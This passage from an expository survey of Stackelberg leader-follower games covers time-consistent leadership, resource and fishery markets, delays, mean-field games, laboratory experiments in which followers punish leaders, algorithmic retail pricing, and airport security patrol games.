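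The leader's conditions for an optimal plan include an extra variable, y, which measures how much the leader gains or loses by having influenced what the follower expected earlier. At the start y is zero, because there are no earlier expectations to respect. A leader that replans later resets y to zero, so the old and new plans can agree at every date only if y is always zero. The equations then require the leader to do nothing and the state to stay at zero, which is impossible if the state starts at any other value.

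If nobody can hold the leader to its plan, the natural alternative is the stagewise solution, which Simaan and Cruz introduced in 1973 for games with separate dates. Tamer Başar and Alain Haurie later extended it to continuous time by shrinking the interval between dates toward zero, but nobody had proved that this limit was valid. Lü and his co-authors instead reach the solution by having the leader use a rule that makes its action proportional to the state, while the follower gives its best reply to the whole rule. The leader looks for a rule that it will not want to abandon at any later date, given that it will go on using the rule afterwards.

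In linear-quadratic games, the resulting equations are the same as those of the stagewise solution, so the new derivation also justifies the old one. Lü and colleagues prove that these equations have one solution over any finite horizon in two cases. In the first, the state and each player's action are single numbers, and the follower's action either always affects the noise by at least some minimum amount or never affects it. In the second, the follower can push the state in every direction without affecting the noise. Earlier existence results relied on a short horizon or on noise that the players could not influence.

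These results concern existence and method and include no comparison with Nash payoffs. The new solution coincides with the stagewise one, so a leader that adopts it will want to keep to its plan, but the general proof no longer guarantees the leader at least its Nash payoff.

### One country that sells and one that buys

Fujiwara and Long (2010), in *Welfare Implications of Leadership in a Resource Market Under Bilateral Monopoly*, compare both kinds of leadership in a single model. One country owns a mine and sells everything it extracts to another country. If the mine has reached depth S, extracting one more unit costs cS. The seller sets a price p and the buyer adds a tariff τ, so consumers pay p + τ and buy

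q = a − p − τ,

where a is the highest price that any consumer would pay. The depth grows at the rate q. The seller maximizes its discounted profit, and the buyer maximizes the discounted sum of its consumers' surplus and its tariff revenue. Extraction slows as the depth approaches a/c, where the next unit would cost as much as anyone would pay for it.

The next table uses their first numerical example, with a discount rate of 5% and c equal to 1. The payoffs come directly from the example, and the starting values follow from their formulas. Prices, tariffs and extraction are in multiples of a, and payoffs are in multiples of a².

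| | Starting tariff | Seller's starting price | Starting extraction | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.258 | 0.386 |
| Seller leads stagewise | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.258 | 0.386 |
| Buyer leads stagewise | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.086 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.371 |
| Seller leads globally | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.307 | 0.350 |
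| Buyer leads globally | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.050 | 0.325 |

A seller that leads stagewise gains nothing, though it loses nothing either. To see why, let k be the future loss to the buyer from extracting one more unit now, which depends only on the depth. At any moment the buyer chooses τ to maximize

½[(a − p)² − τ²] − k(a − p − τ),

and the best tariff is τ = k, whatever the price. Moving first at that moment therefore does not change the buyer's reply. The economists Santiago Rubio and Luisa Escriche had already found in 2001 that the seller's stagewise leadership gives the Nash outcome in a similar model.

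A global seller can change k because it commits to prices at every future depth. Its price starts high but rises by only 0.15 per unit of depth, compared with 0.37 in simultaneous play. Extraction today therefore raises later prices less, so the buyer has less reason to limit it, and the starting tariff falls from 0.26 to 0.09.

The buyer gains from both kinds of leadership. When the tariff rises, the seller's best price at that moment falls by half as much, so even a stagewise buyer can push the price down. A global buyer goes further by promising a tariff that starts at 0.80 and falls steeply as the mine gets deeper. The seller then charges very little at first, because selling more brings it to the depths where the tariff is lower.

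In all three of their numerical examples, global leadership raises the leader's payoff, by 11% to 19% for the seller and by 88% to 113% for the buyer. The follower loses more than the leader gains, so the world total is highest in simultaneous play. Leadership lowers the total because the mine is already being worked too slowly, and each form of leadership that helps the leader slows extraction further. In the first example, the efficient starting rate is 0.2, which would bring the total to 0.4, but the seller's margin and the buyer's tariff together hold the rate to 0.114. Global leadership lowers the total more than stagewise leadership does because it gives the leader more power over the follower.

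Fujiwara and Long restrict the global leader to straight-line rules that it would not later want to swap for another straight-line rule. Without this restriction, the best rule would depend on the depth at which the leader chose it. Even so, a leading buyer would lower the tariff from 0.80 to about 0.67 at the start if it could depart from its rule for just a moment, so it still needs some way to bind itself.

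The ranking of outcomes by world welfare also depends on what the seller controls. In a companion paper, *Optimal Tariffs on Exhaustible Resources*, the seller chooses how much to extract instead of the price. In its numerical examples, both countries do better when the buyer leads than when they move simultaneously. When the seller leads, the buyer does worse and world welfare is lowest.

The gap between global and stagewise leadership can disappear if the leader shares society's objective. Martín-Herrán and Rubio study a regulator that maximizes total welfare and has a tax or subsidy for each action that the firms control. The regulator achieves the efficient outcome whether it chooses the rates afresh at each date or announces a rule at the start, so the two solutions are identical. By contrast, each country in the resource market leads for its own benefit.

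### Leaders and followers harvesting a shared resource

In the one-shot quantity duopoly, leadership raises the combined gain of firms and consumers. Colombo and Labrecciosa (2019), in *Stackelberg versus Cournot*, show that this need not hold when firms share a renewable stock, such as fish. At each moment some firms harvest first and the others follow, and the price depends on the total harvest. Leadership is stagewise because no firm commits to its later harvests. They find that the Cournot outcome can be more efficient than the Stackelberg outcome in the short run, in the long-run steady state and in terms of discounted welfare.

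A small example suggests one reason. Two fleets fish a lake that holds 12 tonnes. Whatever they leave doubles, and they later divide it equally, so each fleet's later catch equals the amount left. Each fleet's payoff is the sum of the logarithms of its two catches, so it ranks outcomes by the product of those catches. For the first fleet this product is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is also the profit formula in the quantity duopoly. In simultaneous play, each fleet takes 4 tonnes and 4 are left. If one fleet leads, it takes 6 tonnes, the other takes 3, and 3 are left.

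The early catch rises from 8 tonnes to 9, but the later one falls from 8 to 6, so the total drops from 16 to 15. The leader still gains. Overfishing of this kind can explain why leadership lowers efficiency later, but not the short-run result, because a larger early catch would benefit consumers at first. Colombo and Labrecciosa's finding also shows only that leadership can be wasteful in such markets, not that it usually is.

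### Actions that take effect late

In the models above, a player's action changes the state at once. Real decisions often take longer to work. A shop's order may arrive a month after the shop places it, which is a delay in the control, meaning the player's action. A fish stock may grow according to its size a year ago, which is a delay in the state. Leaving out random noise, a game with both kinds of delay has the form

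dX/dt = A·X(t) + A′·X(t − δ) + B_F·u_F(t − δ) + B_L·u_L(t − δ),

where X is the state, u_F and u_L are the follower's and leader's actions, and δ is the length of the delay.

Delay makes each player's problem depend on forecasts. The follower pays for an action now, but the action changes the state only after a time δ. By then, random events may have made the change more or less valuable. In the simplest case, where the follower's actions do not affect the noise, its condition for a best action is

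R·u_F(t) + B_F·E_t[p(t + δ)] = 0.

Here R measures how costly the action is, p is the cost to the follower of a slightly higher state, and E_t is the expected value given what the follower knows at time t. The leader must work out how its plan will change these forecasts, and its actions also take effect late.

Meng and Shi (2020), in *A Linear Quadratic Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Game with Time Delay*, treat a general version in which delayed states and actions also affect the size of the random noise. Earlier models left out some of these features, for instance by delaying only the leader's part of the problem. Meng and Shi derive the forecasting condition above in its general form and, under further assumptions, turn it into formulas for each player's strategy in terms of the current state. The follower's main equation is easier to solve than usual because one can work backwards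 in blocks of length δ, solving an ordinary linear equation in each.

Those further assumptions are very restrictive. When a single number describes the state, they require the delayed effect of the follower's action on the state's average path to exactly cancel its effect through the noise. Apart from degenerate cases, an action that does not affect the noise must then have no effect at all. The formulas therefore do not cover the simplest example of delay, an order that arrives late and adds a known amount to the shop's stock, although the forecasting condition does.

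Meng and Shi characterize the leader's and follower's strategies but don't compare the players' payoffs with those in a Nash equilibrium. Their leader announces its whole plan at the start, and the follower knows it before acting, so the static proof still applies if the follower's best plan is always unique. A delay in the effects of actions therefore cannot by itself give a global leader a lower payoff than Nash.

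### Instructions that reach followers late

The leader can do worse than in the Nash equilibrium, however, if the follower learns of the plan itself only after a delay. Suppose the firms in the quantity duopoly produce every month for a year. Firm 1 commits to 6 units a month, but firm 2 hears of this only after five months and produces 4 until then. Firm 1 earns 12 a month at first and 18 afterwards, an average of 15.5, which is below its Cournot profit of 16. As in the one-shot game with a lost message, firm 1 loses because firm 2 chooses its output without knowing of the commitment, but here this lasts only five months. If firm 1 knows about the delay, it can plan to produce 4 for five months and 6 from then on, for an average of 17.2.

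Models with many followers assume that the leader does know something about the delays. In *Mean Field Stackelberg Games* (Bensoussan, Chau and Yam, 2015), a dominating player influences a large population, and its instructions reach each follower after a different delay. Each follower knows its own delay, but everyone else, including the leader, knows only the probability distribution from which the delays are drawn.

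Solving such a game exactly requires tracking how every follower reacts to every other. A mean-field game simplifies this by treating each follower as too small to affect the crowd. The solution starts with a typical follower's best actions, given how the leader and the crowd behave. The crowd's behaviour must then match what its members choose. Finally, the leader chooses its actions, anticipating how the whole crowd will respond.

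Bensoussan, Chau and Yam prove that the games with finitely many followers converge to this simpler one. An optimal solution of the simpler game is then an approximate Nash equilibrium among the followers, so none can gain more than a small amount by changing its actions alone. For the linear-quadratic case, they give explicit solutions and a simple condition under which the followers have exactly one equilibrium and the leader has an optimal plan. In related work, according to *Nonlinear Open-Loop Mean field Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game* (2025), they also let the followers' own past states and actions take effect after a delay.

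*Mean Field Games with Imperfect Information* (Chau, 2017) works out the case where all followers have the same delay, θ. At time t they can respond only to what the leader had done by time t − θ, so the crowd's behaviour is random and depends on the leader's history. The full solution consists of six linked equations. For linear-quadratic games, Chau gives conditions under which the game has exactly one solution for any time horizon, whereas the condition in the earlier work depended on the horizon.

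Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games*, return to delays that each follower knows privately and may want to conceal. They study how many followers a game needs before the mean-field solution is accurate for both the leader and the followers. If the delays can take only discrete values, such as whole days, and fewer than four numbers describe a follower's state, the error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of followers, so halving it takes 16 times as many followers. In a special case where the crowd of followers enters the equations in a simple, separable way, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many. If the players' actions affect the size of the noise, convergence can be slower.

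In these results, "Nash" refers to the followers' game against one another after the leader has chosen its plan. None of the three works measures what the leader or the followers would get if they all chose simultaneously. They show that a leader can plan for delays it cannot observe, as long as it knows how likely they are, but they do not show how much those delays hurt the leader or whether the followers benefit.

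Chau does compare payoffs in a different model, where two leaders govern one population. The leaders' combined cost is lower when they cooperate than when each plays a Nash strategy against the other. In one numerical example, their cooperation leaves the population worse off.

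## Laboratory experiments on leading and following

The theory assumes that a follower chooses the reply that earns it the most. Experimenters can test this directly because they set the payoffs, see every move and can have people play the same game with and without a leader. In experimental markets where players choose quantities, followers often give up some profit to hurt a leader that produces a lot, and both may then earn less than if they had moved simultaneously.

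### Followers who fight back

Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann ran the basic comparison of Stackelberg and Cournot play in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001). Their 134 subjects, mostly students of economics, business and law, played ten rounds each. The price was 30 minus total output, and each unit cost 6 to make. This is the earlier duopoly with price 12 − q₁ − q₂, with outputs doubled and profits quadrupled. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) surveys this and related experiments.

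Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, while others had a randomly chosen partner each round. The table covers random matching. Its average outputs come from *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999). The observed profits follow from those averages and their spread, assuming the two firms' choices in simultaneous play were unrelated.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
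| Output of each firm, simultaneous play | 8 | 8.1 |
| Leader's output | 12 | 10.2 |
| Follower's output | 6 | 8.3 |
| Profit of each firm, simultaneous play | 64 | 61 |
| Leader's profit | 72 | 51 |
| Follower's profit | 36 | 42 |

Both firms earned less with a leader than in simultaneous play. The follower earned more than predicted, but only because the leader produced less than predicted. Total output rose from 16.1 to 18.5 with a leader, so consumers gained about 43 while the two firms together lost about 28. The claim in the paper's title that Stackelberg "beats" Cournot refers to this rise in total surplus.

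When the leader produced 7 units or fewer, followers produced close to their best reply. When the leader produced more, they exceeded their best reply by over one unit on average. In this game, a follower that produces d units more than its best reply loses d², while the leader loses d times its own output. For example, if the leader produces 12 units and the follower produces 8 instead of 6, the follower loses 4 and the leader loses 24.

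When pairs stayed together, competition was less intense, but total output was still higher with a leader than without one.

### Does anyone want to lead?

In their 1999 paper, Huck and colleagues let 70 subjects, acting as firms, decide whether to lead. Each could commit to an output early, without knowing whether its rival was doing the same, or wait and choose after seeing any output the rival had committed to. The standard theory of this timing game predicts that one firm will commit to an output of 12 and the other will wait and produce 6, but this happened in about 5% of markets.

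Forty of the subjects played ten rounds in which the only possible outputs were 6, 8 and 12. The best reply to 6 or 8 is 8, and the best reply to 12 is 6. The table shows how followers responded to each early commitment and the resulting average profits.

| Leader's output | Followers choosing 6 | Followers choosing 8 | Followers choosing 12 | Leader's average profit | Follower's average profit |
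|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 19 | 1 | 60.0 | 78.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 41 | 1 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 51.6 | 29.9 |

Seventeen of the 27 followers who faced an output of 12 produced more than their best reply. Fourteen of them chose 8, and the other three chose 12, which left both firms with no profit. This punishment became more common with practice, rising from 6 of 12 followers in the first five rounds to 11 of 15 in the last five.

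A leader could still protect itself by committing to its Nash output. Of the 45 followers who faced an output of 8, 41 answered with 8, and leaders earned 64.4 on average, just above their Nash profit of 64. These results fit the basic theorem's argument well. Leaders lost money when they tried for more than their Nash payoff and misjudged how followers would reply.

The other 30 subjects played up to thirty rounds with outputs from 3 to 15. They committed early 61% of the time, most often to 8 or 10, and chose 12 in only a tenth of those cases. An early output of 12 earned 33 on average, compared with 59 for 8 and 54 for waiting. Those averages include cases in which both firms committed early, so punishment explains only part of the low earnings from choosing 12.

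These followers moved further from the textbook reply as they gained experience. In theory, a follower cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces. On average, followers cut theirs by 0.15 units in the first fifteen rounds but raised it by 0.44 in the last fifteen. They were rewarding leaders that produced little and punishing those that produced a lot. One subject who nearly always waited copied the leader's output in every round but one. Another, who had often committed to an output of 12, played only 8 in the last ten rounds.

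Players might have punished others to influence how they would act in later rounds. Each session had only ten people, so over thirty rounds two people would meet about three times, though they never knew whom they were facing. This explanation works less well for the ten-round sessions, where two people would meet about once and punishment also increased.

### Both firms worse off

Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) use the same market in their experiment, *Endogenous timing in duopoly*. Their 70 subjects first announced whether they would produce early or late, then learned the order before choosing outputs. In theory, both firms should choose to produce early.

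With random matching, firms chose to produce early 57% of the time in the first ten rounds and 72% in the last ten. One firm still led in 35% of the final markets. Both leaders and followers earned less than firms that produced simultaneously. The difference was statistically significant, although there were only five sessions to compare. In the last ten rounds, leaders produced 9.3 units on average and followers 9.0, outputs at which they would earn 53 and 51. When both firms produced early, they averaged 8.7 units each, at which each would earn 57.

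Sequential play was worse for both firms here. The leader's commitment was binding and followers saw it correctly, but many of them did not choose the most profitable reply. If they cared about more than profit, leaders were predicting their replies from the wrong payoffs. The three-output sessions suggest that a leader could have avoided most of the loss by producing 8.

The result does not hold for stable pairs. In ten pairs that stayed together for thirty rounds, only about half of all timing choices were early. Leaders produced 8.5 units on average in the last ten rounds and followers 7.7, which would earn them 66 and 60. When both produced late, they averaged 7.6 units each, enough to earn 67 each, but when both produced early they averaged 9.7, enough for only 45. Some pairs seem to have used the late date to keep both outputs low.

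Fonseca and colleagues were surprised that so many subjects waited when waiting could put them at a disadvantage. They point to a 2003 finding by Tykocinski and Ruffle that people often delay a decision even when they will learn nothing in the meantime. The pattern was similar to that in the 1999 experiment, where subjects could not see whether a rival was committing early. The share committing early in that experiment was between 56% and 65%, even though theory predicts that a leader will emerge in only one of the two games.

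Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) gave one firm a unit cost of 6 and the other 8. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory predicts that the low-cost firm will lead. Sixty students played twenty rounds with random matching. The low-cost firm led in 31% of the markets and the high-cost firm in 18%, and behaviour did not move towards the prediction. Firms that committed early produced roughly their Cournot outputs, so even those that led rarely tried to exploit their position.

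Müller found the same reluctance in a 2006 experiment where firms could produce some output early and add to it after seeing their rival's first output. Theory allows many outcomes in such games, though a stricter argument selects those with one full leader. Hildenbrand reports that ten pairs played 25 rounds each, and only 8 of the 250 outcomes had one full leader. Once subjects had experience, total output was the same as in an ordinary market where firms choose output simultaneously.

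### Price leaders meet less resistance

A price leader gives its follower little reason to retaliate. In an experiment published in 2002, Kübler and Müller had 120 students set prices for fifteen rounds, some simultaneously and some in turn. Under their payoff table, theory predicted that each firm would earn 53 in simultaneous play, while in sequential play the leader would earn 58 and the follower 68. Hildenbrand reports that under random matching, the median prices of the last five rounds matched the theory in both kinds of market, and at those prices both firms earned more when one of them led.

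Subjects are worse at choosing a leader themselves. Fonseca (2019) studied price-setting firms with different costs. Both firms would earn more, and their profits would be more equal, if the low-cost firm led. Low-cost firms moved early more often than high-cost firms, and between 40% and 57% of observations, depending on the treatment, fitted the theory. But the most common outcome was for both firms to wait. They then mostly set their simultaneous-play prices, with some collusion, and gave up the gain from leadership. Fonseca suggests they may have waited to reduce uncertainty about what the other firm would do.

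### Resentment or limited reasoning?

Followers who dislike earning less than the leader would behave much as these followers did. Suppose a follower counts each point by which the leader is ahead as a loss of α of its own points. If the leader produces 12, the follower values the profit-maximizing reply of 6 at 36 − 36α and a reply of 8 at 32 − 16α, so it prefers to punish the leader by producing 8 whenever α is above 1/5. Against such followers, a leader with three possible outputs earns 48 from choosing 12 and 64 from choosing 8, so it should produce 8, its Cournot output.

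Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer an explanation that does not rely on resentment. In their model, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, and each thinks the others reason fewer steps ahead. For realistic numbers of steps, the model rules out the equilibria with a full leader and produces Cournot outcomes, delay, and early commitments to outputs between the Cournot and leader's levels. With random errors added, the model explains the most important features of the 1999 data.

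Limited reasoning plausibly explains the leaders' choices, since they have to forecast the follower's reply. It is a less convincing explanation for the followers, who can see the leader's output and only need to look up the best reply in a table. Errors alone also would not easily explain why followers replied more harshly to large outputs as they gained practice.

An experiment on lost messages gives further reason to think that followers were punishing leaders. In *Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002), followers either saw the leader's output perfectly or saw nothing. Uninformed followers tried to predict the leader's output and replied well to it. Informed followers produced slightly more than their best reply. If followers were merely confused, we would expect them to reply better when they had more information.

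### Misread, lost and costly observations

Leaders still had an advantage in that experiment, and it was larger when followers were more likely to see the leader's output, as theory predicts when messages can be lost. Leaders did not exploit it fully, which Müller and colleagues attribute to punishment by followers.

The leader's advantage faces a harder test when followers can misread the leader's move, because in Bagwell's pure equilibrium even a rare error destroys it. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller had 142 subjects play a game like Bagwell's, in which each player chooses between S, the Stackelberg output, and C, the Cournot output. Subjects kept their roles and never met the same opponent twice. If both played S, the leader earned 4.80 German marks and the follower 2.40. If both played C, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80.

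The leader wrote a move on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the leader's actual move or a wrong one on the outside. The follower replied before opening the envelope. In the sessions without errors, the follower saw the leader's decision sheet instead.

| Chance of a misread move | Rounds | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round | Leaders' average earnings in the last round |
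|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4.56 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 4.22 |

Bagwell's prediction had some support at first when errors were common, but not once leaders had learned how followers reply. In the sessions with errors, followers who saw the signal for S chose C, as his pure equilibrium requires, in only 16 of 212 cases. The leaders' choices in the final rounds were consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, where the leader plays S with probability one minus the error rate. There were too few signals for C to test the followers' half of that equilibrium properly.

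Oddly, leaders used their advantage more often with 1% errors than with none. Huck and Müller think that subjects in the error-free game grew bored and tried something different, while the envelopes kept the others attentive. Huck and Müller also chose payoffs that made fairness less relevant, since no pair of moves gave both players the same amount. That may be why followers rarely punished leaders. The rarity of punishment makes it easier to isolate the effect of errors, but leaders would probably do worse in the larger quantity markets than they did here.

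In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Morgan and Vardy (2004) charged followers to see the leader's move. The leader's advantage largely survived when the cost was small and disappeared when it was large. In the pure equilibrium, any cost should eliminate the advantage. Subjects did not play the mixed equilibrium either, since they looked less often as the cost rose. The result on imperfectly rational players in *The Fragility of Commitment* may explain why the advantage survived when the cost was small.

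### Giving in turn

Varian's theory predicts that people will give less to a public good when they give in turn than when they give simultaneously, because the first giver can leave the cost to the second. Gächter and his co-authors tested this in 2010 with pairs of subjects and found that total gifts were lower when subjects gave in turn. But second givers sometimes punished a small first gift by giving less than would have been best for themselves. First givers responded by giving more than they otherwise would have, and their advantage was smaller than predicted.

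Followers can punish leaders at little loss to themselves in this game too. In the earlier example with payoffs based on 2 ln G and 1.5 ln G, a keen giver who leads gives nothing and expects the follower to give 1.5. If the follower gives only 1, the follower's payoff falls by 0.11 and the leader's by 0.81. Giving less also reduces the public good, so anyone else who uses it loses, whereas consumers in quantity markets gain when a follower punishes the leader.

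Other experiments have found that a visible first gift can encourage cooperation. These typically use games in which each person would do best by giving nothing, no matter what the others give, so the leader's gift serves as an example. In Varian's game, by contrast, a larger first gift gives the follower a reason to give less.

### From students to firms

The experiments give good evidence about how people reply to a commitment, because the experimenter can compare behaviour with and without a leader. The comparison matters because simultaneous play does not always follow theory either. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) notes that subjects in contests usually spend well above the equilibrium amount. An experimenter who measured only the sequential contest could mistake this general overspending for an effect of leadership.

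The stakes, however, were tiny. In the three-output market, a follower who answered 12 with 8 lost 4 points. Ten points were worth one German mark and only two of the ten rounds counted for payment, so the expected cost of punishing was 0.08 marks, or about 4 US cents. A manager who had to explain a lost million to shareholders might be less willing to retaliate. But a firm that meets the same rival for years has more to gain from a reputation for retaliating than a student who meets a stranger once.

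Firms also make decisions in groups, and earlier work on other two-player games had found that groups come closer than individuals to the theoretical prediction. Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, did not find this in a market with a leader and a follower. Groups and individuals behaved much alike in markets that ran once, and in repeated markets groups were further than individuals from the one-round prediction.

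Behaviour also departs from theory outside quantity markets. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) studied binding commitments made before one person offers another a take-it-or-leave-it division. A commitment to reject proposals can force concessions from the other side. Responders exploited the opportunities this created, but less than theory predicted.

The size of the losses is harder to generalize beyond the laboratory than their cause. In the first experiment, leaders earned about 16% less than firms did in simultaneous play, and followers earned about 30% less. Those percentages depend on the demand, costs and choices built into the experiment's payoff table. Firms in a real industry would have to estimate these conditions themselves, and a follower could think a leader's large output was a response to strong demand when it was an attempt to take the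 follower's market.

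## Evidence from markets, security patrols and learning programs

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely see the same players in the same game both with and without a leader. They can often tell who moves first, but to work out who is worse off as a result, they usually need a model to estimate what simultaneous play would have produced.

### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without revealing which is which.

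| Retailer | When it can change prices | Average price of identical products, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Early each morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Just after midnight on Sundays | 28% higher |
| E | Just after midnight on Sundays | 33% higher |

A retailer that can change its prices only on Sundays becomes a price leader without announcing anything, because faster rivals can read its prices on its website and choose their best replies during the week. The slow retailer knows this, so it should take those replies into account when it sets its prices.

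The fast retailers react to D's price changes. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed the price of a product with weeks in which it did not. In the three days after a change by D, A changed its own price for that product 0.77 more times than it otherwise would have, compared with an average of 5.7. B made 0.32 extra changes, compared with an average of 0.93. Neither changed prices more often before D's change, so a cost increase that hit all the retailers at once is an unlikely explanation. The test only counts price changes, so it does not show whether A and B undercut D's price, matched it or moved away from it.

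To show how speed affects prices, Brown and MacKay use an example with two firms that have no costs. Each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Firm 1 sets its price once per period, and firm 2 can revise its price during the period. Let α be the share of customers who arrive after firm 2 has had a chance to reply. Firm 1 then chooses p₁ to maximize

(1 − α) · u₁(p₁, p₂) + α · u₁(p₁, b(p₁)).

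The first part treats firm 2's price as given, as in simultaneous play, and the second accounts for firm 2's response to firm 1's price. The solution is p₁ = 3/(3 − α), and firm 2 charges (1 + p₁)/2.

| | Equal speeds (α = 0) | Firm 2 replies halfway through (α = ½) | Firm 2 replies at once (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow firm's price | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Fast firm's price | 1 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Slow firm's profit | 1 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
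| Fast firm's profit | 1 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

A delayed reply weakens price leadership gradually, much as lost messages weaken quantity leadership. Both firms earn more than in simultaneous play, and the follower gains more than the leader, as the theory of price leadership predicts. The slow firm has no reason to catch up, because each firm would earn 1 again if both could reprice twice per period. One of them would then pay up to 8% of its profit to become slower.

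### Who gains and who pays

Brown and MacKay fitted a demand model to the five retailers' average prices and market shares, and used it to calculate what the retailers would charge if they all set prices simultaneously. The table shows how prices and profits change when the retailers move from simultaneous pricing to pricing at their actual speeds.

| Retailer | Change in price | Change in profit |
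|---|---|---|
| A | +4.5% | +22.0% |
| B | +10.1% | +6.4% |
| C | +5.1% | +11.1% |
| D | +1.9% | +4.5% |
| E | +1.7% | +3.8% |
| All five | +5.2% | +9.6% |

Every retailer gains, whether it leads or follows, but consumer surplus falls by 4.1%. The combined surplus of firms and consumers falls by only 0.3%. If the same effects applied to all personal care products that these retailers sell online, worth about $6 billion a year, consumers would lose about $300 million a year.

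These estimates assume leadership, because Brown and MacKay chose the demand figures that made a model with leaders fit the observed prices. They also assumed that all five retailers have the same unit costs, and they estimated market shares from Google searches. The model assumes that fast retailers respond before slow ones have sold much, but in the data the responses took about two to three days, so the model may overstate the effect of leadership.

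The price gaps between retailers are also weaker evidence of leadership than they first appear. In the simulation with simultaneous pricing, D would charge 32% more than A, and E would charge 36% more, so differences in speed slightly narrow these two gaps. In the model, D and E charge high prices mainly because a larger share of their customers would not consider another online retailer. Speed matters more for B, which would charge 2% more than A under simultaneous pricing and 8% more in the model with leaders.

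A study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors allows a more direct comparison, because stations adopted pricing software at different times. Brown and MacKay report that, in the study's two-station markets, prices rose only when both stations had adopted the software. If one fast station were enough to make its slow rival a price leader, prices should have risen after the first adoption.

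The result fits better with collusion, or with each firm committing to a rule that responds to the other's price. In the two-firm example, suppose each firm runs a program that sets its price at 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both then charge 1.5 and earn 1.5, which is the most they could earn together, and neither can gain by changing its program. Prices are higher than under simultaneous play, although neither firm leads.

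In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown warned that a fast pricing program can look competitive because the firm that uses it charges less than its rivals, even though the program may raise prices at every firm. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay (2022) treats this as a consumer harm separate from collusion. Regulators could stop pricing programs from using rivals' prices. They could also limit how often firms change prices, as Austria and Australia have done for petrol stations. If such a rule made firms set prices simultaneously, economists could compare prices before and after it and rely less on simulations.

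### Patrols that nobody may be watching

Security forces may plan their patrols on the assumption that attackers will study them first, when the attackers are not watching. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) asked when the best patrol against an observant attacker is also a good choice against one that has seen nothing.

According to Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues (2010), police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since 2007 to randomize road checkpoints and dog patrols. A similar program, IRIS, helps to assign US air marshals to flights. Both programs calculate the best mixed strategy to commit to, assuming the attacker knows its probabilities. But learning those probabilities can be difficult, especially if the officers are undercover, and an attacker may strike without trying to learn them. The force is then playing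 a simultaneous game, where a different strategy may be best. In Conitzer's game, for example, the leader should play Down about half the time if the follower knows the leader's probabilities, and never otherwise.

Korzhyk and colleagues studied security games in which the attacker chooses one target and the defender assigns units to schedules, which are sets of targets that one unit can cover together. Guarding a target makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if a unit is always free to skip some targets on its schedule, every best commitment for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender also cannot pick the wrong Nash strategy, because each one is a best reply to every Nash strategy of the attacker.

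The proof uses the fact that the defender's Nash strategies in these games are the patrols that minimize the attacker's highest expected payoff. Suppose that a best commitment were not one of these patrols. The defender could then switch to one of them and reduce its coverage of certain targets until the attacker preferred the same targets as under the original commitment. Those targets would still have more coverage than they had originally, so the defender would do better, and the original commitment could not have been the best. This argument works only if the defender can reduce coverage of one target without affecting the others.

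### When the two patrols differ

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the defender cannot do this. The defender has one unit, which guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender's payoff comes first.

| Target attacked | If guarded | If unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2 | 9, 5 |
| 2 | −2, 3 | −3, 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The defender would much rather face an attack on target 1 than on target 2. If it guards the first pair with probability p, the attacker expects 5 − 3p from target 1 and 4 − p from target 2. These payoffs are equal when p is 1/2, so a defender that the attacker is watching should guard each pair half the time. Under the optimistic convention, the attacker then chooses target 1, and the defender gets 9.5.

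In simultaneous play, the attacker has no reason to attack targets 3 or 4, so the defender always guards the first pair. The attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2.

A defender that does not know whether the attacker is watching should usually assume the attacker is. Splitting its time lowers the defender's payoff from −2 to −2.5 if the attacker has seen nothing and goes for target 2. Always guarding the first pair lowers it from 9.5 to −2 if the attacker is watching. On these figures, the defender should split its time if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 24 chance that the attacker is watching.

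The conflict disappears if the unit can also guard target 2 alone. The best commitment is then to guard the first pair two thirds of the time and target 2 alone the rest, and this is also a Nash strategy. The defender gets 9⅔ if the attacker observes the patrol. It still gets only −2 if the attacker does not, but no other patrol would do better against such an attacker in equilibrium.

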